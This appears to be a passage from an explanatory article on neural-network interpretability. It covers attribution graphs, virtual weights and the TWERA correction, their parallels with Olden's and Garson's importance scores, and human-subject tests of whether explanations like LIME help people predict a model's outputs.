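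Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training the substitute takes 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for one with 9 billion. The substitute may not always be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding internal features, and traces circuits through neurons using gradients. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than their substitute, but they used a different baseline and different measures, so it is still unclear whether the substitute is needed. Researchers can try the substitute-based method with the public library *circuit-tracer*.

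### Virtual weights and an old problem

An attribution graph is a local explanation. Its global counterpart is the virtual weight, which describes the direct connection between two internal features on any prompt. Each layer adds its output to a shared vector called the residual stream, from which later layers read. If internal feature s writes to coordinate k of this vector with weight d(s,k), and a later feature t reads from it with weight e(k,t), the virtual weight is

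V(s,t) = Σₖ d(s,k)·e(k,t)

where d(s,k) adds up what s writes at all layers before t. This is the arithmetic of the connection-weight score, with coordinates in place of hidden units. (The comparisons with Olden's and Garson's scores are our own, not Ameisen and colleagues'.) The product is easier to justify here, because the coordinates have no activation function. Apart from a normalisation step, the slope of 1 that Olden's score assumes is correct.

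Garson's algorithm also has a counterpart for attribution graphs. To find the most influential parts of a graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each arrow, scale the arrows into each node to sum to 1, and add up the products along all paths. For a graph with one hidden layer, this is exactly the weighted form of Garson's algorithm, applied to contributions on one prompt instead of to the weights alone. It has the same weakness, which is that two paths both count as influential even if they cancel each other.

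Two internal features that are never active together can still have a large virtual weight, because millions of features share the residual stream and nearly all of them have some connection. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. Connection weights have a similar problem, since a large weight product through a saturated hidden unit has no effect on the output for real inputs. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding interference was the main reason for studying attribution graphs.

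The remedy is also similar, as it brings in the data. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how active s is when t is active:

TWERA(s,t) = V(s,t)·E[a(s)·a(t)] / E[a(t)]

where a is the activation and the name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. A virtual weight of 5 between features that are never active together becomes 0. A weight of 0.5 becomes 2 if s always has an activation of 4 when t is active. The corrected connections were easier to interpret, but some tiny weights became large merely because the features often occur together. The correction also misses suppression. If s always switches t off, the two are never active together, and TWERA is zero however important the connection is.

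Goel, Kauvar and Turner (*Circuits Updates*, May 2026) tested whether TWERA helps to predict what an internal feature does. One of their examples has two features for "green". Suppressing one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass to "Red", while suppressing the other did not change it. TWERA linked the second mainly to colour codes in computer code. They collected ten such groups of similar-looking features and asked the language model Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to affect the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5, the ranking improved from 0.457 with example texts alone to 0.381 with the TWERA connections added. Goel and colleagues call the improvement modest and the work preliminary, and ten groups are too few for a precise estimate.

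### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Researchers can test explanations on people in much the same way. In their 2020 paper *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested LIME and four other kinds of explanation for classifiers of movie reviews and tabular income data. In one test, participants studied examples with explanations, then predicted the model's output for new inputs without explanations. In another, they saw an input and the model's output, then predicted how the model would classify an altered version of the input. Hase and Bansal compared the accuracy of these predictions with and without the help of explanations.

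LIME improved participants' predictions for the tabular data, but there was no clear evidence that it helped with the movie reviews. Among the other methods, only one based on similar examples had a clear benefit, and only in the test with altered inputs. Smaller benefits are still possible, and the study tested local explanations, not global rankings. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much they helped, which is another reason to distrust the intuition many practitioners rely on when scores disagree. A company that plans to show scores to its staff could run the same kind of test on its own model, with the people who will use it.
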